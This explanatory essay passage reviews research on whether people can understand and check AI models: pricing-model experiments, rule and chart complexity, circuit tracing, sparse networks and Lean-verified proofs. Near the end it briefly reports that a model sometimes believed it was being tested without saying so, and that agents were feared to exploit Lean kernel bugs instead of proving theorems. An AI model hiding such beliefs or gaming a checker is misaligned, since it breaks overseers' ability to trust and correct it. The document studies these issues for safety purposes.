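| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Best with the small visible model | No significant difference | Worse with visible workings |
| 2. Prices divided by ten, to match typical US homes | 750 | Best with the small visible model | No significant difference | Worse with visible workings |
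| 3. People priced every apartment before meeting the model | 1,000 | Not tested | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4. Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | 800 | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with visible workings, unless people got the warning |

The small model has an advantage in the first column, but visible workings do not always help people predict a model. In the first two experiments, people who saw the full workings of the large model predicted its output worst, even worse than people who saw no workings. They could have calculated the answer, but they would have had to do eight multiplications and add the results for every apartment. Each step is easy, so the result may reflect how much effort people will make more than how many variables they can combine. People who saw no workings had a different task, because they had to remember prices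 from earlier apartments.

On ordinary apartments, people with any of the models made better estimates than people with none, but they would have done better still by copying the model's price. Showing people a short formula did not make them follow the model more closely. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the small visible model than in the large hidden one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this made no difference to the prices they gave.

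The third experiment measured influence more directly, by how far people moved from their first estimate toward the model's price, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved half the distance. This share did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one. Attributing the large hidden model's prices to a human expert instead of a model also made no significant difference.

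### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

Both models added $350,000 to the price for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers exploited this flaw by inventing an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The small model's price for it is 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000. To spot the error, a person only has to notice that two of the bathrooms are spare and doubt that they are worth $700,000.

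In the first experiment, people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not (*p* = 0.003), and the same happened in the second experiment (*p* < 0.001). The apartment had no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates. The results were less consistent for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see the model's workings and people who could not did not differ significantly in how far they departed from its prediction, but those who could see them made worse estimates of the apartment's sale price. People without a model came closest to the sale price on average.

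Of the three senses of checking, this task comes closest to finding an error with the material in view, because the screen showed the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms and, for half the participants, the formula. But participants were asked to price apartments, not to look for errors, and a reviewer looking for errors might well have done better.

### Too much information or attention in the wrong place

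Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons why showing people how a model works could make its mistakes harder to spot. One is information overload, because a display full of numbers may keep people from noticing that an apartment is odd. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. Before making their own estimate, people typed in the price they expected the model to give. Those who understood the small visible model could work out that it would give the odd apartment a high price, so they typed a high number. Those with a hidden model often assumed that it would account for the strange layout, so they typed a lower one.

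Anchoring could explain why the harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people had their own earlier estimate in front of them. Pricing the apartment unaided may also have helped by giving them a chance to notice the bathrooms. The fourth experiment was designed to separate these two explanations. It used only the small model, and people no longer guessed the model's output, which removed the high anchor. It added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the formula gives $1,140,000. For both odd apartments, half the people saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account.

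Without the message, people who could see the model's workings again stayed closer to its inflated prices (*p* < 0.001 for both apartments), so anchoring on a guess about the model can't be the whole explanation. With the message, people corrected the model more, and the difference between those who could see its workings and those who couldn't was no longer significant. The difference disappeared for the first apartment (*p* = 0.996), but the evidence is less clear for the stranger one (*p* = 0.101).

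The researchers took this as support for overload, but the visible formula had only two multipliers and a constant, which is well within any estimate of working memory capacity. The earlier experiments had also shown no strong effect of the number of features on people's ability to correct mistakes, though eight visible features should overload people much more than two. The formula may instead have directed people's attention elsewhere, because it gave them a calculation to follow that did not require comparing bathrooms with bedrooms. The red message named those two features, so it would have helped under either explanation. The researchers did not measure mental effort or track where people looked, which could have helped to distinguish overload from misdirected attention.

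Either way, the difficulty was that people didn't think to compare two small numbers on the screen, not that they had too many variables to combine.

The researchers had found the flaw by reading the formula, and they note that this would have been harder with a hidden model. Visible workings therefore helped people studying the model to see where it would fail, even though they hindered those using it to price one apartment after another. This supports Rudin's argument that developers of high-stakes systems should look for a readable model, but it doesn't support showing the model to every user. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the workings until a user asks for them, warning users about unusual cases, and having users make their own estimate first. They tested only the warning as a remedy, though the third experiment gives tentative support for having users estimate first.

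They also found that people can learn something from a short visible model. In a pilot for the third experiment, people priced a series of apartments, seeing the model's price after each estimate. Those with the small visible model soon gave first estimates unusually close to the model's predictions before seeing them. They had probably learned the rule of $350,000 per bathroom, which is useful for ordinary apartments but misleading for unusual ones.

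### Longer rules, new words and repetition

A set of rules can grow in more ways than by adding features. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, compared three of them: adding length, defining new concepts and repeating terms. They wrote decision sets by hand about the tastes and illnesses of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. A small set in the same style might look like this:

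```text
windy means: checking the news or coughing

windy and weekend:     grains or vegetables
laughing and weekend:  dairy or spices
```

The odd definition of "windy" comes from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the study. The rules can also be written without the new word if the first rule starts with "(checking the news or coughing) and weekend".

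People answered three kinds of question. In simulation, they chose a suitable food for an alien who was, for example, coughing at the weekend. In verification, they said whether rice would satisfy that alien, using a list that classed rice as a grain. In the counterfactual task, they said whether the answer would change if the alien were laughing instead of coughing, which it would, because rice would no longer satisfy the alien.

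All three tasks mainly test whether people can combine facts that are in front of them. The rules stayed on the screen, so people had little to recall. In the verification task, people only had to say whether a recommendation fitted the rules, which they took to be correct. Lage and colleagues left finding errors in a model to future work.

They cite Miller's limit of about seven items as a reason to expect some limit on the size of an explanation, and they tested rule sets of two, five and ten lines. Three lengths are too few to show whether performance suddenly worsens near seven lines, and the analysis assumed each added line has the same effect.

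The researchers ran six experiments with 150 people each, three about food and three about medicine. They analysed data from 367 of the 900 participants and excluded the others, mostly for failing the practice questions. The table shows how much each change affected how long people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
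| One more item in each recommendation | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more defined concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant terms | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |

New concepts slowed readers most, and their effect was significant in both settings. Length had a significant effect in only one setting after correction for the number of tests (the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which). Repetition had no significant effect in either setting.

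The comparison between lines and concepts is not quite like for like, though. The researchers wrote the questions so that people needed every concept to find the answer, which meant each new concept added a step to the reasoning. Readers could skip lines that did not apply, so a new line mostly added text to scan. Naming a concept also adds a line, but at about a second per line, that accounts for little of the six seconds.

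People were faster when the rules spelled out each concept in full than when the rules used names defined separately. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, because names make the rules shorter. They suggest that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer to work out an answer from one long line rather than two short ones. They call the definitions "cognitive chunks", but readers had little chance to learn each name as a unit, because the names were new to them and each appeared only twice in the rules. Shapiro's trees, by contrast, used familiar names such as "sheltered". Dividing a long definition into named parts, as software engineers have recommended since the 1970s, probably saves effort only when the names are familiar or people use them often enough to learn them.

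The result for repetition matters for designing learning methods. Lakkaraju's method for decision sets favours rules that overlap less, while Lage and colleagues argue that designers should focus more on length and new concepts. But Lage and colleagues varied how often a term appeared and did not vary how often two rules gave conflicting answers.

None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants gave slightly fewer correct answers when recommendations were longer, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants had been told to put accuracy before speed, so they could take longer on rule sets they found difficult. The practice questions had also screened out many of the people most likely to make mistakes. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer account of the experiments, reports that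 accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time limits. A model that only slows down a careful reader may therefore cause errors when the reader has a deadline.

People made more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and usually took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. Someone who can say what a model will do in one case may still have trouble saying what would change its answer.

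### Counting the bends in a graph

Some models are easier to show as graphs than as rules. A generalized additive model has a curve for each feature, showing how much that feature adds to the prediction at each value, and adds these amounts together to make the prediction. For house prices, one curve might rise with the number of rooms while another falls with pollution. A sparse linear model replaces each curve with a single multiplier, which can be drawn as one bar on a chart, and leaves out the least useful features. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for building models between these two and choosing among them using a measure of cognitive load.

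The measure counts visual chunks. A curve has one chunk for each stretch between turning points, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. A straight-line graph and a bar each have a fixed weight:

load = sections of curves + 1.83 × straight-line graphs + 0.686 × bars

A chart with one three-section curve, two straight-line graphs and five bars would score 3 + 3.66 + 3.43 = 10.09. Features that the model leaves out add nothing to the score.

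The weights come from data on 305 people, who each studied one of 27 charts with 4, 8 or 12 features, knowing that it would disappear before the questions began. Abdul and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted study time. Together with age and how well people remembered the chart, the counts explained about a third of the variation in the logarithm of study time.

The calibration gives little support for counting bends, however. When the number of curved graphs was held constant, more sections went with shorter study times (a coefficient of −0.073). A section has a positive weight in the final formula only because the researchers merged its coefficient with that of the graph itself (0.385). They could do this because the number of sections per curve was fairly constant, at about 3.4. The measure therefore mostly reflects the number of curved graphs.

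The weight for bars also seems to be on the wrong scale. The fitted equation assigns 0.048 to a bar and 0.039 to a section of a curve, so a bar counts as 1.23 sections. The published weight is 0.686, which is close to the ratio between a bar and a straight-line graph. With a weight of 1.23, the example chart would score 12.81, and a chart made only of bars would look much less simple.

### Training for smoothness and choosing by load

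COGAM does not charge for visual chunks while it trains a model. It looks for the curves that make this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ (*y*ⱼ − Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ ∫ *f*ᵢ″(*t*)² d*t*

The first part is the squared error, where *y*ⱼ is the true price of house *j* and *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢⱼ) is what the curve for feature *i* adds to the predicted price. The second part penalizes "wiggliness", measured by how sharply each curve's slope changes. A larger λ gives smoother curves and usually a less accurate model.

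A smoother curve can have more chunks than a rougher one. A gentle ripple has many turning points, but its penalty under this formula is small because its slope hardly changes. The penalty may be much larger for a curve that climbs steeply and then levels off, even though it counts as a single chunk.

The program trains many models, each with a different mixture of curves, straight lines and omitted features. It tries only some of the possible mixtures, first dropping the features that least help predict the outcome and straightening the curves that are already closest to straight lines. After training, the designer compares the models' accuracy and load and picks one.

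Abdul and colleagues mapped this trade-off on four data sets. On two of them, including house prices in Boston, some of the mixed models were as accurate as the full set of curves and had a load as low as the sparse linear model. On another, accuracy fell steadily as the load fell. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the curves. The amount of accuracy lost by using a simpler model therefore depends heavily on the data, as it did for Ustun and Rudin's risk scores.

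### Easier to remember, harder to use

The researchers then tested three models of Boston house prices on people. One used only bars, one used only curves, and the third was a COGAM mixture chosen for its good balance of accuracy and load. Of the 1,858 people who tried the survey, 398 passed a test of reading graphs. Those who passed had to memorise one model's chart and redraw some of its graphs. With the chart back on the screen, they answered questions such as how much the price would rise if one feature changed from one value to another.

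People studied the bars and the mixture for less time than the full set of curves and remembered them better. One participant who had memorised the curves said that some were hard to tell apart from random noise. But people answered the questions about changes most accurately with the curves, less accurately with the mixture, and least accurately with the bars.

The simplest chart was among the easiest to recall but was the hardest to reason with. A curve lets the reader find the two values and compare their heights. A bar gives only a multiplier, so the reader has to do the arithmetic, and some people found negative multipliers confusing. Abdul and colleagues had calibrated their measure on the time people took to memorise a chart, so it is a poor guide to how easily people can use a chart they have in front of them. They did not test whether people could tell when a model was wrong.

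Other work also suggests that no single measure of simplicity suits every purpose. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and others let people's performance guide the choice of model, and found signs that different measures of simplicity worked best on different data sets. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that a model should be simple for people to think about, which may not mean simple for a computer to run. A linear model with convoluted features can be harder to follow than a neural network.

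In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) question whether simpler rules are always more interpretable, and focus on whether people find a rule plausible. Plausibility matters for getting people to accept a model, but it is a doubtful aim when they need to check one, since a reviewer has to notice when a plausible rule is false.

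### Adding up the bars

People in these experiments used the same display in different ways, and their scores alone do not show how each person used it. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, tried to identify these methods by asking 20 students to think aloud while predicting which of two labels an AI system would give a case. Each case had five features, such as the acidity, sulphates and alcohol of a wine. The students saw either no explanation, bars showing how important each feature was to the decision, or bars that also showed which label each feature favoured.

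Without an explanation, the students focused on the few features that seemed to matter and ignored the rest, even though there were only five in total. With bars that showed a direction, all of them eventually added up the bars for each label, looking mostly at the longest ones. With bars that showed only importance, their methods varied more. Some students remembered earlier cases that were similar on the most important features. Others looked for patterns in the bar lengths and ignored the features' values, a method that could not work reliably.

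CoAX turns these methods into a computer model of the reader. In most versions, it stores earlier cases, retrieves those most similar to the new one, and predicts the label that most of them had. Older cases are harder to retrieve, and each simulated reader compares only a certain number of features. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested 335 people online and searched for the method and settings that best matched each person's answers.

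The researchers found no consistent relation between the number of features a simulated reader attended to and how often it predicted the AI's label correctly. This is weak evidence against strict limits on the number of features, because they inferred the number from as few as 18 answers per session and considered only one to four of the five features. The result does not show that people would cope equally well with 30 features.

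It is also uncertain how well the computer model describes people's reasoning. It gave the highest probability to people's actual answers, but when the bars showed a direction, two ordinary machine-learning methods did better on a measure that penalises methods for having more adjustable settings. Random guessing fit the answers of about 14% of participants better than any of the methods did.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested the simulated readers with one to nine features. On the wine data, accuracy fell as features were added if there was no explanation, and rose if the bars showed a direction. The researchers suggest that overload caused the fall, but they present this as a hypothesis to test on people, because the simulated result depends on the model's assumptions about memory and attention.

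The answers from real people show a problem with using predictions to measure understanding. The table gives the share of the AI's labels that people predicted correctly. The first two columns are for people who trained with directional bars and were then tested with and without them.

| Data | Bars still shown | Bars removed | Never saw an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 86% | 80% | 68% |
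| Wine quality | 84% | 67% | 61% |
| Forest type | 95% | 57% | 58% |

On the forest data, people predicted the AI's answers almost perfectly while they could see the bars. Once the bars were removed, they did no better than people who had never seen them. They had learned to read the answer from the chart, but apparently little about how the features led to it. On the income data, more of the benefit remained after the bars were removed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of explanations for patterns in time series, similarly warns that someone might predict a model's output well just by associating a highlighted shape with a label, without understanding the rule behind it.

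In the test with bars, people combine numbers they can see, while in the test without bars they rely on what they remember from training. Neither test requires them to judge whether the AI is right. People scored a point for matching the AI's label even when it was wrong, and the three AI systems were wrong in 12% to 21% of cases.

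## Attempts to divide neural networks into parts a person can follow

The longest formula in the apartment experiments had eight features and fitted on a screen, whereas a large language model uses billions of learned numbers, called weights, to choose each word. No engineer decided what any of these weights is for. Some developers have proposed building AI systems from readable steps instead, with as little neural network as possible. Others train the network first and then look for small parts that a person can follow.

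### Human-like steps

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed the first approach in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which called for AI that would, for example, play chess well for the same reasons that people do. Conjecture did not aim to copy the brain, so each part of a system could run on any kind of code or network, as long as it did what a person's reasoning would do at that point and nothing unexplained happened in the background. Slatter had used the name "cognitive emulation" decades earlier for expert systems that copy human thinking.

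Conjecture used the word "magic" for computation that works although nobody understands how, which includes most of modern machine learning. The company expected to need some magic, but wanted engineers to keep it to a minimum and record where it was. Programmers who use the language Rust similarly mark code "unsafe" where the usual guarantees about memory do not apply. Conjecture called a system "bounded" if its developers could predict its abilities and keep them within a human-like range.

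Neither idea limits how much a reader has to keep in mind. A system of ten thousand steps, each simple enough for a clerk, could have human-like abilities and still be far too large for anyone to understand. Conjecture also conceded that much of human intuition is Magic, which weakens the case that human-like reasoning would make programs readable.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described the intended product as a library of small modules, each built for a specific task. Users would be able to read and edit the steps and correct errors. Conjecture accepted that such systems would be less powerful than a superintelligence and considered this an advantage.

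### From a sheet of paper to a library of programs

In December 2024, two of the company's founders, Leahy and Alfour, gave a more detailed plan in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They wrote that people want AI to carry out the kind of instructions they could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. The sheet of paper is the closest they came to a size limit. They cited no memory research and gave no maximum number of steps.

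The roadmap has five phases. The first two provide a platform for running programs that call language models and a programming language for writing them. By the end of 2024, Conjecture had opened the platform, Tactics, to users, along with an early version of the language, CTAC. The third phase combines many such programs while keeping the whole manageable. In the fourth, developers would teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time and check what it had learned. Leahy and Alfour wanted to train "empty" language models for this phase on patterns without facts, so that developers would know every fact added later. They said this was too expensive for them and worked on adjusting existing models instead. The fifth phase is cognitive emulation itself.

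One of their examples is a single line of code that asks a language model for a random fluffy mammal and stores the answer. Anyone can read the line, but if the model answers "alpaca", the program doesn't show why. A line that asked a model whether to approve a loan would be just as short. As with Muggleton and Michie's electronic diary, a person could check the rule but not what carried it out.

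Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short programs, or skills, that later skills could reuse. They liked that Voyager stored what it learned as code that people could read. But alongside sensible skills such as "craftChest", they found badly chosen ones such as "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A library of short programs can still be hard to follow, because a reader has to understand how overlapping programs differ as well as what each one does.

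Leahy and Alfour proposed having people review code before it runs, pause it while it runs and examine a record of what it did. They also wanted to revive and improve measures such as cyclomatic complexity. The existing measures would not help much, since they poorly predict whether a reader will understand a program correctly. Leahy and Alfour reported no test of whether people could find mistakes in programs written with their tools.

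Conjecture admitted that its approach was slower. It noted that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, required far more work by human experts than AlphaZero, yet AlphaZero is stronger and in some ways simpler. A developer who insists on readable steps may therefore fall behind one who doesn't. Leahy and Alfour assumed in their plan that society would choose not to race towards superintelligence.

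### Tracing one answer through a network

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, which show the steps a trained language model took to produce one word in response to one prompt. Its first example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG".

The obvious parts to put in such a graph are neurons, the network's basic computing units, but many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the layers that contain the neurons, made of units that are easier to interpret. (They call these units features, although in a risk score a feature is an input.) Training made this sum as small as possible:

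error in imitating the original layers + λ × penalty for active units

The penalty resembles the one SLIM applies to each feature in a risk score, but it applies only to units that are active at a given moment, so the total number of units can still be very large. The largest substitute for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units, with an average of about 235 active for each token (a word or part of a word).

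The best substitute for a smaller research model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections, called error nodes, that make the output match exactly, but nobody knows what these nodes represent. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much information it takes from each earlier token.

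With attention fixed, the input to each unit is a simple sum. Suppose a unit for saying "DAG" receives 3 from one unit, 2 from another and −1 from a third, so its input is 4. A reader can consider these contributions one at a time, as when adding up a risk score, so the step is easy by Halford's measure. It is easy partly because the graph leaves out how the model's attention was computed, where some of the most complicated interactions occur.

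### From millions of connections to a few boxes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, the connections between nodes. The researchers prune it by estimating how much each node influences the answer, directly or through other nodes. They ignore whether an edge is positive or negative and scale the edges leading into each node so that they sum to 1. Suppose the answer takes 0.6 of its input from node A and 0.4 from node B. If A takes half of its input from C and half from D, and B takes all of its input from D, then C's influence is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and D's is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

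For a full graph, the program puts the scaled edges in a table, or matrix, *M*. It then adds up the influence along paths of one edge, two edges, three edges and so on:

*M* + *M*² + *M*³ + … = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹ − *I*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence remaining in the pruned graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The table shows the effect of different settings on the graph for another acronym prompt. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph still explains, counting anything pruned as unexplained.

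| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning removes nodes from the explanation without changing the model, and completeness falls faster as the graph gets smaller. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node removed. Going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, or about 0.004 per node, ten times as much. The 27-node graph still has almost four times as many nodes as Miller's seven. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary" and say they set them by hand to keep the important paths in a graph of manageable size.

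Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers also group nodes by hand. In the "DAG" example, three units respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers merge the three into one box, called a supernode. The finished diagram has one box for each important word. Each of these leads to boxes for saying the word's first letter, which lead to a box for saying "DAG". The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods could produce all the groups they needed.

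Grouping nodes in this way is chunking, done by the person who draws the diagram for the person who reads it. It is also the step whose loss was not measured. Ameisen and colleagues did not score their groupings and left readers to judge whether they made sense. They deliberately did not calculate the completeness of the final diagrams, because these often omit parts that are necessary but "boring", such as units that recognise a prompt as arithmetic. The figure of 0.70 therefore applies to a graph of 55 nodes, not to the handful of boxes that most people will look at.

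### Checking the diagram against the model

The researchers test a diagram by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the effects match its predictions. For 36 + 59, the diagram shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the total. When the researchers suppressed the units for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the correct tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the units for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The diagram correctly separates the two kinds of path but doesn't predict every result.

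Labels can be wrong too. From examples of text alone, the researchers thought one unit responded to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They corrected the label by plotting the unit's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can test a unit labelled "harmful request" on every possible input. A reader of the diagram has to trust its labels, much as a reader of code trusts the name of a procedure.

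Some graphs do not show the computation the researchers wanted to explain. When asked in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answered B. The graph showed that a unit that responds to text following "(B)" led to this answer. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model did so through attention, which the graph did not explain. In a request for malicious software written with scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

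Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, according to an overview by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

### Training a network to have fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its performance on that task, and called what remained a circuit.

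One task is to close quoted text in Python with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. A person can follow the whole circuit, including why the model attends to the opening mark, which an Anthropic graph would not explain.

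On average across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. That is a large improvement, but a circuit may still be too large to follow. For example, a circuit of 1,600 connections would shrink to 100, still too many to consider together. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by adding connections, so they faced the same choice between size and completeness that Anthropic did.

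The researchers have good evidence that the circuits matter. When they disabled only the few parts in a circuit, the model became much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. But the researchers chose the tasks, and a circuit for quotation marks doesn't show what else the model might do.

Setting more weights to zero makes a network of a given size easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the network larger eases this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than leading models have. They have also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two, hoping to use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one.

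A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain many of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. It also counts every zero as explained, since a missing connection does nothing. This makes the explained share of the network look large, but a person who knows what each weight does separately may still not know what the weights do together.

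Neither company's researchers based the size of their graphs or circuits on psychology, and neither tested whether readers could use them to predict a model's behaviour or find a fault. Ameisen and colleagues do discuss "cognitive load", and say that each unit should make sense on its own so that nobody has to think about all of them at once. They also measure simplicity by the average length of the paths from prompt to answer, reasonably assuming that paths with fewer links are easier to follow. Such assumptions should be tested on readers, because the simplest chart in Abdul's experiments was the hardest to use.

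### Are the neurons readable already?

Anthropic's substitute units would be unnecessary if the original neurons made sense. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons do make sense. Cammarata had helped to popularise the opposite view, partly through the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks this neuron was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

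On this account, a neuron that seems to have unrelated functions has usually extended one function to related ones. A neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how much weak activity he includes and what he counts as one job; psychologists have the same trouble deciding what counts as one chunk.

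In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons matter at once. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity for each token in a related model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. No people took this test, which is fairly easy because random text will seldom resemble what the neuron responds to.

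Keeping 7.8% of the neurons still leaves 320 in each layer for every token. The number also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a writer using the name inneratom-ai, applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may be cleaner in Cammarata's sense even though a reader has much more to follow. Bain and Muggleton's cap on the length of each definition likewise didn't limit the total a reader had to follow.

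Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most advanced models, and Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch. Hilton's 0.01% refers to how much of a model's working anyone can explain, while Cammarata's 90% refers to how many of its neurons have a job that a person could describe, so the two estimates don't really conflict. Someone could likewise know what every word in a legal code means without knowing what the code requires. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is also uncertain how far the results apply to the leading companies' own models, because outsiders don't know how those models are built.

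### What an incomplete account can support

A short account of a large network leaves most of it out, but it can still show that a mechanism exists. For example, if suppressing the units for a number ending in 6 changes the last digit of a sum, those units contribute to the answer, whatever else the account omits. An incomplete account cannot rule out a harmful mechanism, however, because that mechanism may be in the part left out.

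An attribution graph normally shows only active units, so it can also leave out the explanation for a model's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku has units that make it decline to answer, and units that respond to well-known names suppress them. If the model invents facts about a person, the explanation may be that the units for declining were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues could add these units to the graph by comparing a real name with an invented one, but only because they already suspected what to look for.

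Anthropic no longer makes a complete account its main goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models misbehaved in particular incidents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

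Some of the new tools produce ordinary sentences instead of diagrams. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. This encourages more informative descriptions but doesn't directly reward readability or truth.

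Reading a paragraph takes much less effort than tracing a graph of 55 nodes, and the method has led to important findings. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used it to discover that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and then confirmed this by other methods. Lindsey still considers such tools too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. Investigators get a specific claim to test only when a description mentions something suspicious.

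## Checking AI-written proofs and code that are too long to read

People who cannot follow how an AI model works can still check what it produces, and a computer can do nearly all of the checking for a mathematical proof. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and published the proof on 20 November 2026. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. But the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct the day after it was published, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

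### What the machine checks

An author can write a Lean proof by hand, have an AI write it, or use commands that search for the missing steps. In every case, Lean turns the proof into a complete chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules of logic. For example, if earlier steps established A and that A implies B, the kernel accepts B. When a proof uses an earlier result, the kernel uses only the exact statement of that result and doesn't recheck its proof. A longer proof takes more computing time, but its individual steps are no harder to check.

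All of this depends on the kernel being right. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel during 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. He had not seen an agent do this unasked. He responded with con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under his supervision. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked the proof. A bug in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still cause a wrong answer. Breitner used AI to produce a second version, con-ron, in Rust, because the same bug is unlikely to exist in both versions.

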